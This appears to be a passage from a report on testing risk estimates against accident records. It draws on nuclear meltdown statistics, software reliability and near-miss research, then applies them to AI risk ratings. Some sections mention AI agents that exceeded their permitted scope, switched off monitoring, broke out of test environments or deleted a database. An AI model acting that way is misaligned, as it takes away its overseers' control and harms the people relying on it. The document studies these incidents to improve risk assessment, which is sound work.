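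METR assessed Sol in June and helped to investigate an attack involving Sol in August, so a full review of the reasoning behind the June judgement would have required METR to investigate itself. In American aviation, the FAA certifies aircraft and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. An AI evaluator could similarly let another organisation review its estimates after an incident, along with a few of its estimates for models that have caused no trouble.

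## The view that only a long record can judge an estimate

A reviewer who compares several risk estimates can see which argument looks weakest, but not how often arguments of that quality turn out wrong. Learning that requires comparing many estimates with what happened. On this view, one accident or one year without an accident is too small a sample to judge an estimate.

Some pooling is unavoidable when a system can suffer the accident only once. Nuclear engineers measure risk by core-damage frequency, the yearly rate at which reactors melt or badly damage their fuel. Since a reactor will do this at most once, *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) calls "frequency" an unnatural concept. For a whole fleet, it is simply the number of damaged cores divided by the number of reactor-years, the total time all the reactors have run.

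Nuclear power is a good test of this view because its engineers published an estimate early and people have collected evidence ever since. The industry now has more than 20,000 reactor-years of operating experience, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

### The 1975 estimate and the accidents since

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its first full estimate of the risk of a meltdown, it had no American meltdowns of the relevant kind to count. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) instead screened thousands of possible accident sequences and used fault trees to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. This method produced the figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Across the 100 reactors the NRC expected the country to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

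Critics thought the team was far too sure of itself. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes what followed in a short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disowned the study's executive summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident restored the study's reputation, because the team had named small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both had happened. But it was slight evidence against the study's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors had run for only about 2,000 years in total by 1980, so at that rate there was about a 10% chance of a meltdown that soon.

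Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. These and Three Mile Island are the three accidents counted in the previous section, but other counts are possible. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, found eight damaged cores in the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012. Raju included partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, and counted the three Fukushima reactors separately.

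| What counts | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 4% |
| The same, plus Saint-Laurent (twice) and Greifswald | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |

The last row overstates the evidence. Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own years to the total, which is reasonable when calculating a rate. But the 1 in 700,000 figure was calculated as if the eight accidents were independent, and one tsunami caused three of them.

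One could also argue for leaving Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent off the list, because the 1975 team studied only the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States. Chernobyl was a Soviet design, and the Saint-Laurent reactors were cooled by gas. The team also gave an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, which implied between four and five accidents worldwide by 2012. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against the headline figure than against the range around it.

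Nobody keeps a complete official list of nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency rates their severity but publishes no full history. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed a history from the literature, with the warning that its results were uncertain because the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy.

### Different rates from the same accidents

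Researchers who agree on which accidents to count can still disagree about the accident rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, started from ten core melts since 1959, some in experimental reactors, and counted Fukushima as one. They ran four statistical models, each with and without Fukushima.

| Assumption about the meltdown rate | Per reactor-year, before Fukushima | After | Change |
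|---|---|---|---|
| It has never changed | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| The same, with an engineering estimate as the prior | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | up 8% |
| It has fallen steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | about 3 times |
| Recent years are a better guide than old ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | about 44 times |

If the accident rate has never changed, Fukushima is one more accident on top of nine and hardly changes the estimate. If reactors have been getting safer, the early accidents are weak evidence about modern reactors, which had an excellent record until 2011 and a much worse one afterwards. In the last model, evidence loses about 19% of its weight each year, so an accident ten years ago counts for about an eighth as much as one today.

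Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred the last model because their tests rejected the assumption that each year's accidents are independent of earlier ones. They argued that a large increase was realistic, since Fukushima revealed weaknesses that other plants probably shared, such as outdated estimates of natural hazards and regulators too close to the industry. Their abstract gives the increase as tenfold, however, and 44 times is hard to believe. With 433 reactors in the world, a rate of 1 in 510 means nearly one meltdown a year, and there has been none since. (The model would have lowered its own estimate with each quiet year, but it started very high.)

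Half a century of data does not settle what one accident shows, because the answers range from 8% to 44 times, depending on how far the old data still applies.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, tried to make up for the small number of meltdowns by counting lesser accidents too. They collected 174 events at nuclear facilities of all kinds and measured each by its cost, including a value for any lives lost. Accidents costing at least $20 million became much rarer after Chernobyl, then settled at two or three a year for every 1,000 reactors, or about one a year worldwide.

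The costs were less reassuring, because although the typical accident became cheaper after Three Mile Island, the worst ones became far more expensive. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the damage from all 174 events. The four largest releases of radiation were also bigger than the pattern of smaller releases would predict, which may mean that accidents escalate once they pass a certain point. So a long record of small failures may be a poor guide to the largest ones. Wheatley and colleagues put the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima at 50% within 50 years, but acknowledged "tremendous" uncertainty. When they later expanded the data to 216 events, the period became 60 to 150 years, according to an abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative.

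Raju asked only whether the manufacturers' figures could be right, because there have been too few accidents to estimate the true rate. The French company Areva claimed a core-damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million for its newest reactor, and the American company Westinghouse claimed about 1 in 2 million. Raju calculated that, given the accidents so far, the chance that the true rate was as low as either figure was less than 1 in 10¹⁷. Allowing for steady improvement in safety raised that chance to at most about 1 in 100 billion.

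That conclusion depends heavily on how much improvement in safety one allows for. Raju assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days, and said readers could choose another limit. The World Nuclear Association cites a 2010 international report in which the calculated chance of a large release fell 1,600-fold between the first generation of reactors and the newest. That figure comes from the kind of calculation Raju distrusts, so it can't be used to defend such calculations. But a limit of 50 rules out most of the claimed improvement before any data comes in. The record refutes the idea that reactors in general melt once in a million years, but it is much weaker evidence about a new design that has hardly run.

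Rose and Sweeting (2016) found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, which implied slightly more than one in the following decade. None occurred, but at their rate there was about a one in three chance of that, so it would be unfair to call their estimate wrong.

Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, show how far apart the two sides remain. For a fleet of 400 reactors, estimates based on past events imply a major accident about every 25 years, while those based on engineering analysis imply one about every 2,500 years.

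### How little a clean record proves

The 1975 team thought it "significant" that American reactors of the type it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. It is easy to work out how significant. If the chance of a meltdown is p per reactor-year, the chance of none in n reactor-years is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

When no events have occurred in n trials, statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would have made that record less than 5% likely. That happens when np is above ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate they would not reject, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/n. For 200 reactor-years, the bound is 1 in 67. The record ruled out a meltdown every 50 reactor-years, which nobody expected, but could not distinguish a rate of 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 200.

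Raju found the same mistake in India, where a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission had called the chance of a nuclear accident "1-in-infinity". India had run its reactors for 394 reactor-years without a major accident. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 130 per reactor-year. If Indian reactors were only as safe as the world average, calculated from eight damaged cores, they would still have had about an 81% chance of running that long without a major accident.

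To support a figure of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation, so the whole world would need about 72 years. A single accident in that time raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, because the calculation must now allow for one event as well as none:

$$e^{-np}(1+np)=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad np\approx 4.7$$

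The world would then need about 47,000 reactor-years, or 114 years at the fleet's present size. The best plants now running have a calculated frequency of about 1 in a million, according to the World Nuclear Association. Checking that figure would take more than 7,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about computers in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aircraft makers were starting to rely on flight-control software that was supposed to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for a time T without failing, and nobody had any view of its failure rate beforehand, so that all rates seemed equally likely. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

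$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

When t equals T, this chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in 114 years, provided that the tests resembled real flights and nobody changed the program.

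Engineers usually know something beforehand from the software's design and how they built it. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nearly all the support for a very low estimate of the software's failure rate has to come from this knowledge, because no practical amount of testing can provide it. The same is true of any very low risk estimate, so a few years without an incident are almost no evidence for one.

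A short record is much better at discrediting a low estimate than at supporting one. Boeing expected the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but Raju notes that it happened twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 74,000. Supporting the figure would have taken 30 million hours without smoke.

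The same asymmetry applies to an assessor's own record. Suppose an assessor makes 300 independent estimates of 1 in 1,000. If the estimates are right, two or more of the events will happen only about 4% of the time. If the true chance is 1 in 100, two or more will happen about 80% of the time. So 300 estimates are usually enough to reveal that they are ten times too low, although it would take about 3,000 with no events to show that the true chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000. People who insist on a long record before criticising an assessor are asking for more evidence than they need.

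### Counting the accidents that nearly happened

A regulator can learn more from a record by including precursors, lesser events that could have been the first step towards the harm. The NRC has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the reviewers of the 1975 study had recommended. A typical precursor is a loss of outside electricity, or a backup generator that would not have started if needed. Analysts enter the failed equipment into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by this figure, the conditional core damage probability.

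The programme starts with the reports that plants file when something goes wrong. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 of them for 2024. The NRC screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors. An earlier NRC report counted 138 precursors in a decade. The most recent one it classed as "significant", meaning a conditional probability of at least 1 in 1,000, was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Leaking acid there had corroded most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

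Analysts can tell very little from a decade with no meltdowns, but they can use 138 precursors to learn which safety systems fail most often and whether things are getting worse. With some more arithmetic, they can also estimate the meltdown rate.

However, the conditional probabilities come from the same sort of model whose estimates people want to check. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled all but one. An analyst who assumed independent failures would have regarded the failure of one or two generators as a trivial precursor.

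Precursors can sometimes correct the model as well. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC noted that experience had revealed kinds of failure that were less well recognised in 1975, including hidden dependencies between safety systems. It also advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, because the models might still be incomplete.

Counting near misses helps only if people treat them as warnings, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described several in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably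 than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

Near misses also made people bolder. In a simulation, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who knew that the rover had come through similar conditions before were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same information about the odds. NASA's managers had reasoned in much the same way about the shuttle's O-rings. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when a description stressed how close the disaster had come, and less cautious when it stressed that the disaster had not happened. The NRC's practice of giving each precursor a probability is less open to this effect, because a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same whether or not people felt relieved afterward.

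### Counting failures of AI systems

AI developers already have long records for some kinds of failure. OpenAI used a simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. Staff took real conversations between users and the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic graders to find violations. At the forecast rate, about 1.2 million turns should contain 100 violations, enough to measure the true rate to within about 20%.

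OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer kinds of violation. This is a fair test of the simulation, but an easier one than forecasting a new model, because GPT-5.5 had taken part in the original conversations. The sample excluded conversations with images or sound and those from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

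Nothing like this is possible for OpenAI's judgement that Sol was below the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, or for any company's estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose developers have 40 advanced models in use at any time, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 750 calendar years. Counting tasks instead of model-years would not solve this, though the count would grow large within days. A million tasks by one model are not a million independent trials, because any flaw in the model is present in all of them and may appear only in conditions that none of them included.

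Lesser incidents are more common, and developers have begun to publish them. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Calculating a rate from these cases, as one can from the nuclear accident record, also requires the number of tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if OpenAI's agents carried out a million comparable tasks in the same period, but about 1 in 53 million if they carried out a billion. A developer that searches all its agents' transcripts from a given period, as Anthropic has done with some of its own, can at least report how many it searched.

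Shared causes make the numerator uncertain too. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part, just as people count Fukushima as one accident or three. One is the better count for estimating how often tests go wrong like this, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and were communicating with one another.

The number of published cases also depends on how carefully companies look for them and whether they report them. The cluster in May and June may mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worse in those months, or that its staff searched those months more carefully after the July attack. Similarly, Wheatley and colleagues thought that nuclear plants had probably begun to report more of the cheaper accidents after Three Mile Island. American nuclear plants must by law report certain events, even when doing so hurts their reputation.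 An AI company that publishes 19 cases may look worse than a competitor that has investigated nothing, especially if companies are ranked by their number of incidents.

Even a complete count would soon be out of date, because developers replace their models every few months. By the time anyone has a useful record for one model, people are using another, so there may be no stable reference class (a set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency). Nuclear engineers face a milder version of this problem. The 1975 team warned against multiplying its figure by 1,000 to get the risk for the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later designs would be different and probably safer.

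Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers routinely price insurance for companies that learn and change, and still find regular patterns in the losses. This is a good reply for ordinary losses. But they also point out that insurers limit how much they will pay and leave extreme losses to governments, so insurers' practice is not evidence that anyone can price a catastrophe in a changing industry.

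Analysts can also keep the old data but give it less weight, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque did, but this limits how large the record can get. If evidence loses 19% of its weight each year, 433 reactors can never provide the equivalent of more than about 2,300 reactor-years, and a clean record of that size gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 780. AI evidence presumably loses weight faster. If it loses half each year, 40 models can never provide more than 80 model-years' worth, and the bound is 1 in 27.

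Engineers who design a new system face the same shortage and use judgement to make up for it. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, note that designers often learn about experience with the previous generation of equipment through expert opinion, because the full data arrives too late. That is reasonable, but someone still has to check whether the experts' opinions are any good.

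An assessor usually outlasts the models it assesses. A company may release four models in a year and judge all of them by similar methods, so the methods can build up a record even if no single model does. This requires the methods to stay reasonably constant. OpenAI's changes to its simulation may well have improved it, but they also meant the company could not check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It could have kept running the old version alongside the new one until the results were in.

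Being good at forecasting harassment would not prove that an assessor is good at forecasting catastrophe. OpenAI forecasts harassment by sampling what a model does in ordinary conversations, and catastrophe by arguing about what a model could do in conditions nobody has yet seen. A more relevant record would come from events of intermediate rarity, such as an agent getting out of a test environment, switching off its monitoring or deleting data it was told to keep. If assessors gave a probability for each of these before every large test or release, they could have several hundred resolved forecasts within a few years. Many of the events would share causes, so the forecasts would provide fewer independent tests than that, but a tenfold error would probably still show.

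## Whether the incident was the event the estimate was about

Most risk ratings that AI companies publish are about catastrophe, and the incidents so far have fallen far short of that. After an incident, a defender of a reassuring rating can say that the catastrophe still hasn't happened, and a critic can reply that a catastrophe would begin in just this way. They may agree on the probability theory and still disagree about the rating, because they disagree about which event it covered.

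### Two ways to reach 1 in 10,000

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, each put the chance of a catastrophe from a company's AI agents at 1 in 10,000 a year. Both think a catastrophe would start with agents breaking out of a test environment. Ana expects a breakout about once in 100 years and gives each one a 1 in 100 chance of escalating into a catastrophe. Ben expects a breakout about once a year and gives each one a 1 in 10,000 chance of escalating.

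| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Breakouts expected per year | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance that a breakout escalates | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Annual chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, if breakouts turn out to happen about yearly | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If breakouts turn out to happen about once a year, Ana has to multiply her estimate by 100, but Ben can leave his alone.

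One breakout in the first year is strong evidence, though not proof, that breakouts happen yearly. A year with exactly one breakout is about 37 times as probable if they happen yearly as if they happen once a century. A reader who was 90% sure of Ana's rate of one a century, and thought the only alternative was Ben's rate of one a year, should now be about 20% sure of Ana's. The breakout is no evidence against Ben's rate, because no other rate makes exactly one breakout in a year more probable.

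If an assessor has published only the figure of 1 in 10,000, nobody can say what the breakout shows about it. The assessor can also adopt Ben's reasoning afterwards, whatever they believed before. An incident short of catastrophe can test an estimate only if the assessor has already published the steps of reasoning behind the estimate.

The breakout is consistent with Ben's estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on his figure for the chance that a breakout escalates, which is very hard to check. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 breakouts without a catastrophe, compared with about 300 for Ana's. A few harmless breakouts are better evidence against pessimists' high figures than for Ben's low one. If each breakout had an even chance of escalating, the chance of seven harmless ones in a row would be less than 1%.

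Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps can also mislead, because the steps may not be independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

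Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the company's agents have some dangerous ability. With it, they have a 1 in 10 chance of breaking out each year, and a breakout has a 1 in 10 chance of escalating. Without it, neither can happen. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a probability of 1 in 100, so an assessor who multiplied the averages would get Ana's 1 in 10,000. The correct figure is

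$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}=\tfrac{1}{1000}$$

A breakout would then show that the agents have the ability, which would raise next year's risk to 1 in 100. Ana therefore needs to estimate how likely escalation is after a breakout, rather than how likely it is for agents in general.

### Which incidents are precursors

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions. This definition is too loose to settle whether a particular incident was a near miss, because almost any misbehaviour could have caused a loss if enough conditions had been different. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists how to recognise when a minor deviation is a warning of something worse as an open research question. If assessors specify in advance which events would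 count as precursors, they don't have to decide after an incident, when people know which answer suits them.

In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) found 22 publicly documented incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 in which an AI agent exceeded its permitted scope or tried to. That is slightly more than one a month across the industry. Even if few of them were first steps towards a catastrophe, an assessor who had assumed that agents almost never overstep their limits should revise that assumption.

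Bouke also splits the chance of an escape on each attempt at a task into two factors:

$$e=a\times b$$

Here *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permitted scope, and *b* is the chance that its environment lets the action succeed. An agent that tries in 1 of every 100 runs, in an environment that lets 1 in 10 tries succeed, escapes in 1 of every 1,000 runs. So does an agent that tries in 1 of every 10 runs, in an environment that lets 1 in 100 tries succeed. If both agents moved to an environment with no barriers, the second would escape ten times as often as the first.

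In 20 of the 22 incidents, nothing in the environment stopped the agent's action from taking effect. This figure probably makes the barriers look weaker than they usually are, because companies have less reason to report failed attempts.

An agent's chance of escaping also depends on how readily it gives up. Suppose it can't finish a task within its limits, and on each attempt it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and a 9 in 1,000 chance of stopping safely. With unlimited attempts, it will escape in 10% of runs. If it never stops, it will eventually escape in all of them. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 20 recorded both safe stopping and rule-breaking. None reported everything needed to estimate the whole process, so an assessor who wanted to publish these steps would often lack the data.

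### Defences after a failure

After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, nuclear experts, officials and commentators gave various reasons to keep trusting nuclear risk assessments. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) sorts these into four defences: the assessment had not really failed, it was unlike other assessments, people had broken the rules, or experts had since fixed the fault. Downer thinks all four contain some truth. Scientists do not abandon a theory at the first contrary result, and someone who finds that water boils at 98°C probably has a faulty thermometer. But if an assessor may use any of the four defences after any accident, no accident can show that the assessor was wrong.

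**The estimate was misread.** David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, said soon after the tsunami that the affected plants, including Fukushima, had performed as designed. The wave was far higher than the designers had planned for, so on this view their calculations had not failed. Downer replies that choosing which floods to plan for is part of assessing the risk.

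Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of melting down in a year when no flood exceeds ten metres. If a higher flood comes once in 1,000 years on average and always causes a meltdown, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. The first figure is correct for years without such a flood, but anyone who takes it for the total risk will underestimate that risk by a factor of about 100.

An assessor can fairly say that people misread an estimate if its limits were clear beforehand. Anthropic's April rating, for instance, excluded honest mistakes by the model, so an honest mistake would not contradict it. If the assessor announces the limits only after the incident, that defence makes the estimate untestable. Even when the limits are stated in advance, readers cannot work out the total risk unless someone also estimates how often events will fall outside them.

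One way to defend a risk estimate after an accident is to say that it applied to other systems. Western officials called Chernobyl a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one. After Fukushima, many commentators blamed Japanese regulation or the age of the plant. Downer points out that American engineers had designed the reactors, that 23 American plants still used the same type, and that regulators had repeatedly reassessed them by newer standards and found them safe.

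This defence is fair when the systems differ in the part that failed. If the coding agent deleted a database because of a permission that no other agent has, the deletion shows little about the others' permissions, though it may still show something about an assessor who failed to check it. AI developers change their models so often that they can nearly always point to some difference. One test is whether the assessor had used the failed system's good behaviour as evidence that similar systems were safe. If so, the failure should also count as evidence about those systems.

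**People did not follow the rules.** Investigators found that the operator of the Fukushima plant had covered up breaches of regulations for years. But people in every large organisation break rules sometimes, and Downer argues that an assessor who ignores this makes the same kind of mistake as one who miscalculates how often earthquakes happen. Rules can also be ambiguous or fail to cover an emergency, and then even obedient staff have to improvise.

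Small rates of rule-breaking matter most when the estimate is very low. If staff seriously breach a safety rule in 1 year out of 10,000, and 1 breach in 10 causes an accident, these breaches alone make the risk 1 in 100,000 a year. An estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 would be at least ten times too low, even if the engineers had calculated everything else correctly.

The defence is fair if the assessor stated the rule, had good evidence that people would follow it, and allowed for the times they wouldn't. A company can reasonably say that its estimate assumed working safeguards, but someone still has to estimate how often its staff will switch them off. When the AI agent itself breaks the rule, the defence fails, because the estimate usually covers whether the agent will obey.

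After the Fukushima accident, the American nuclear regulator found that its own assessments had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began to correct them. But it then licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to make the changes that came out of its review. Its chairman voted against the licences for that reason.

A repair can make this defence true of the present risk, but it can't rescue the old estimate. Suppose that after the coding agent deletes the database, a customer puts the chance of another deletion next year at 2%. The company then removes the agent's permission to write. The customer thinks there is an 80% chance that this removes nine-tenths of the risk and a 20% chance that it does nothing. The new risk is

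$$0.02\times(0.8\times0.1+0.2\times1)=0.0056$$

or about 0.6%. The customer has good reason to feel safer, but no reason to think better of the original estimate. If the assessor overlooked one permission, there may be others, and removing this one does not make the assessor more careful.

Downer goes further and argues that assessors can never know how much better a corrected assessment is, because accidents sometimes happen in ways that nobody anticipated. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since NASA's repairs after Challenger measurably reduced the shuttle's risk, but it is a good reason to distrust a claim that a repaired system is now almost perfectly safe.

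After a repair, an assessor should publish one estimate of the risk at the time of the incident, revised in light of what the incident revealed, and another of the risk now. If the company rates the risk "very low" both before the incident and after the repair, readers can't tell whether the incident made no difference to the original estimate or whether the risk had been much higher than anyone thought.

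### Why ratings in words are hard to contradict

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the report, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, as he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

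The report had no single meaning to test, because one member meant a 20% chance of an attack in 1951 and another meant 80%. An attack would have surprised the first member and been what the second expected. No attack took place, but neither outcome could have shown whether the report was wrong.

Kent drew up a table that assigned odds to phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about five. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought such precision was bogus. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a later survey by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

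The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar table, in which "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated what probabilities its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the table, and others saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

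When the sentences had no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%. Having the table to consult made little difference. Only 7.5% of the volunteers who had it gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely within the IPCC's limits, compared with 4.6% of those who didn't. Putting the numbers in the sentence helped more, lowering the median to 17%, but that was still above the IPCC's limit. A later study of 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same pattern. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they had the numbers.

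An event counts more heavily against an estimate that gave it a lower probability. If the estimate was "very unlikely", a reader who took that to mean 33% could trust it almost as much after an incident, while a reader who took it to mean 1 in 1,000 could lose all trust in it.

The description of the event may also be vague. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents, where readers could disagree about what counts as large or abrupt as well as about the probability. They advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible. A company that rates the risk of "serious harm" has the same problem, even if it gives the risk as a percentage.

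Vague words make an assessor harder to refute clearly but don't seem to protect the assessor's reputation. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. Some read that it was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, others that there was a 20% likelihood, and others still that it was "unlikely (20% likelihood)". When the lava did go that far, the volcanologist lost the most credibility after using only the word and the least after using only the number. Combining the two was significantly worse than giving the number alone. One explanation is that people hear "unlikely" as a promise that something won't happen.

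Borrowing the IPCC's scale would not be enough for AI companies, because its lowest category, anything below 1%, covers both 1 in 200 and one in a million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses probability bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of exact figures. Such bands would let a company admit that it can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 while telling readers that it doesn't mean 1 in 100. They would also show the size of a revision, whereas a change from "very low" to "low", like Anthropic's in August, shows only the direction.

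### What to write down beforehand

An assessor can do more than publish the steps, and can also say how much particular events would change the estimate. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that breakouts happen only once a century, and thinks that otherwise they happen about once a year. Her 1 in 100 chance of escalation assumes that a breakout would have to get past two independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in 10. Allowing for the possibility that she is wrong about breakouts, her estimate for the first year is about 1 in 920, not 1 in 10,000. She could publish this table with it:

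| What happens in the first year | Annual chance of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|
| No breakout | 1 in 2,000 |
| One breakout, and the first safeguard stops it | 1 in 120 |
| Two breakouts, and the first safeguard stops both | 1 in 100 |
| One breakout, which gets past the first safeguard | 1 in 12, until someone repairs it |

The last row assumes that the first safeguard is useless until repaired, which may be too pessimistic after one failure. But Ana would have chosen that rule before she knew whether it would embarrass her. Once the table was published, neither she nor her critics could easily claim that a breakout meant nothing, or that it meant a catastrophe was certain.

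Recent work on quantitative AI risk models provides parts of such a table. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage. Experts give a range for each, and a computer combines the ranges by drawing many random samples from them. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses don't rise, its makers can look for the mistake. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), links the factors to indicators such as benchmark scores, so that modelers can update the estimate by a method chosen in advance when a score improves. An incident could also serve as an indicator if experts said beforehand how it would change their estimates.

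Bouke's model gives a rule for revising how many attempts an agent is allowed per run. If an agent escapes once in 1,000 attempts and nothing else ends the run, a company that will accept a 5% chance of escape per run can allow it 51 attempts. If escapes turn out to happen once in 100 attempts, the limit falls to five. The rule holds only if the chance of escape stays the same from attempt to attempt, which it may not if the agent learns from its failures.

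The workshop Jackson and colleagues describe focused on when to revise a risk model. Participants wanted developers to record every assumption in the model and the evidence for it, and generally agreed that developers should update the model when the evidence changes, not only on a schedule. Jackson and colleagues suggest several triggers, including a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption, but do not say how much each should change an estimate. They note that near misses in AI are poorly documented, which makes it hard to check any of these risk models against events.

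*CENTRY* (2026) proposes to monitor risk continually, using ratings of a system's data, hardware and models. It defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a period. This is useful for comparing systems, but it can leave out as much information as a probability alone does. An accident that costs $1 million every year and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of one that costs $10 billion have the same expected harm, but a single small accident would be the kind of event the estimate was about only in the first case.

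Some experts at the workshop doubted that detailed models were worth building, because so many poorly supported numbers could give a false sense of accuracy. This is a good reason to publish a few rough steps instead of dozens of precise ones. Ana's two steps were enough to expose a hundredfold error, and the test would still work if an expert got each step wrong by a factor of three.

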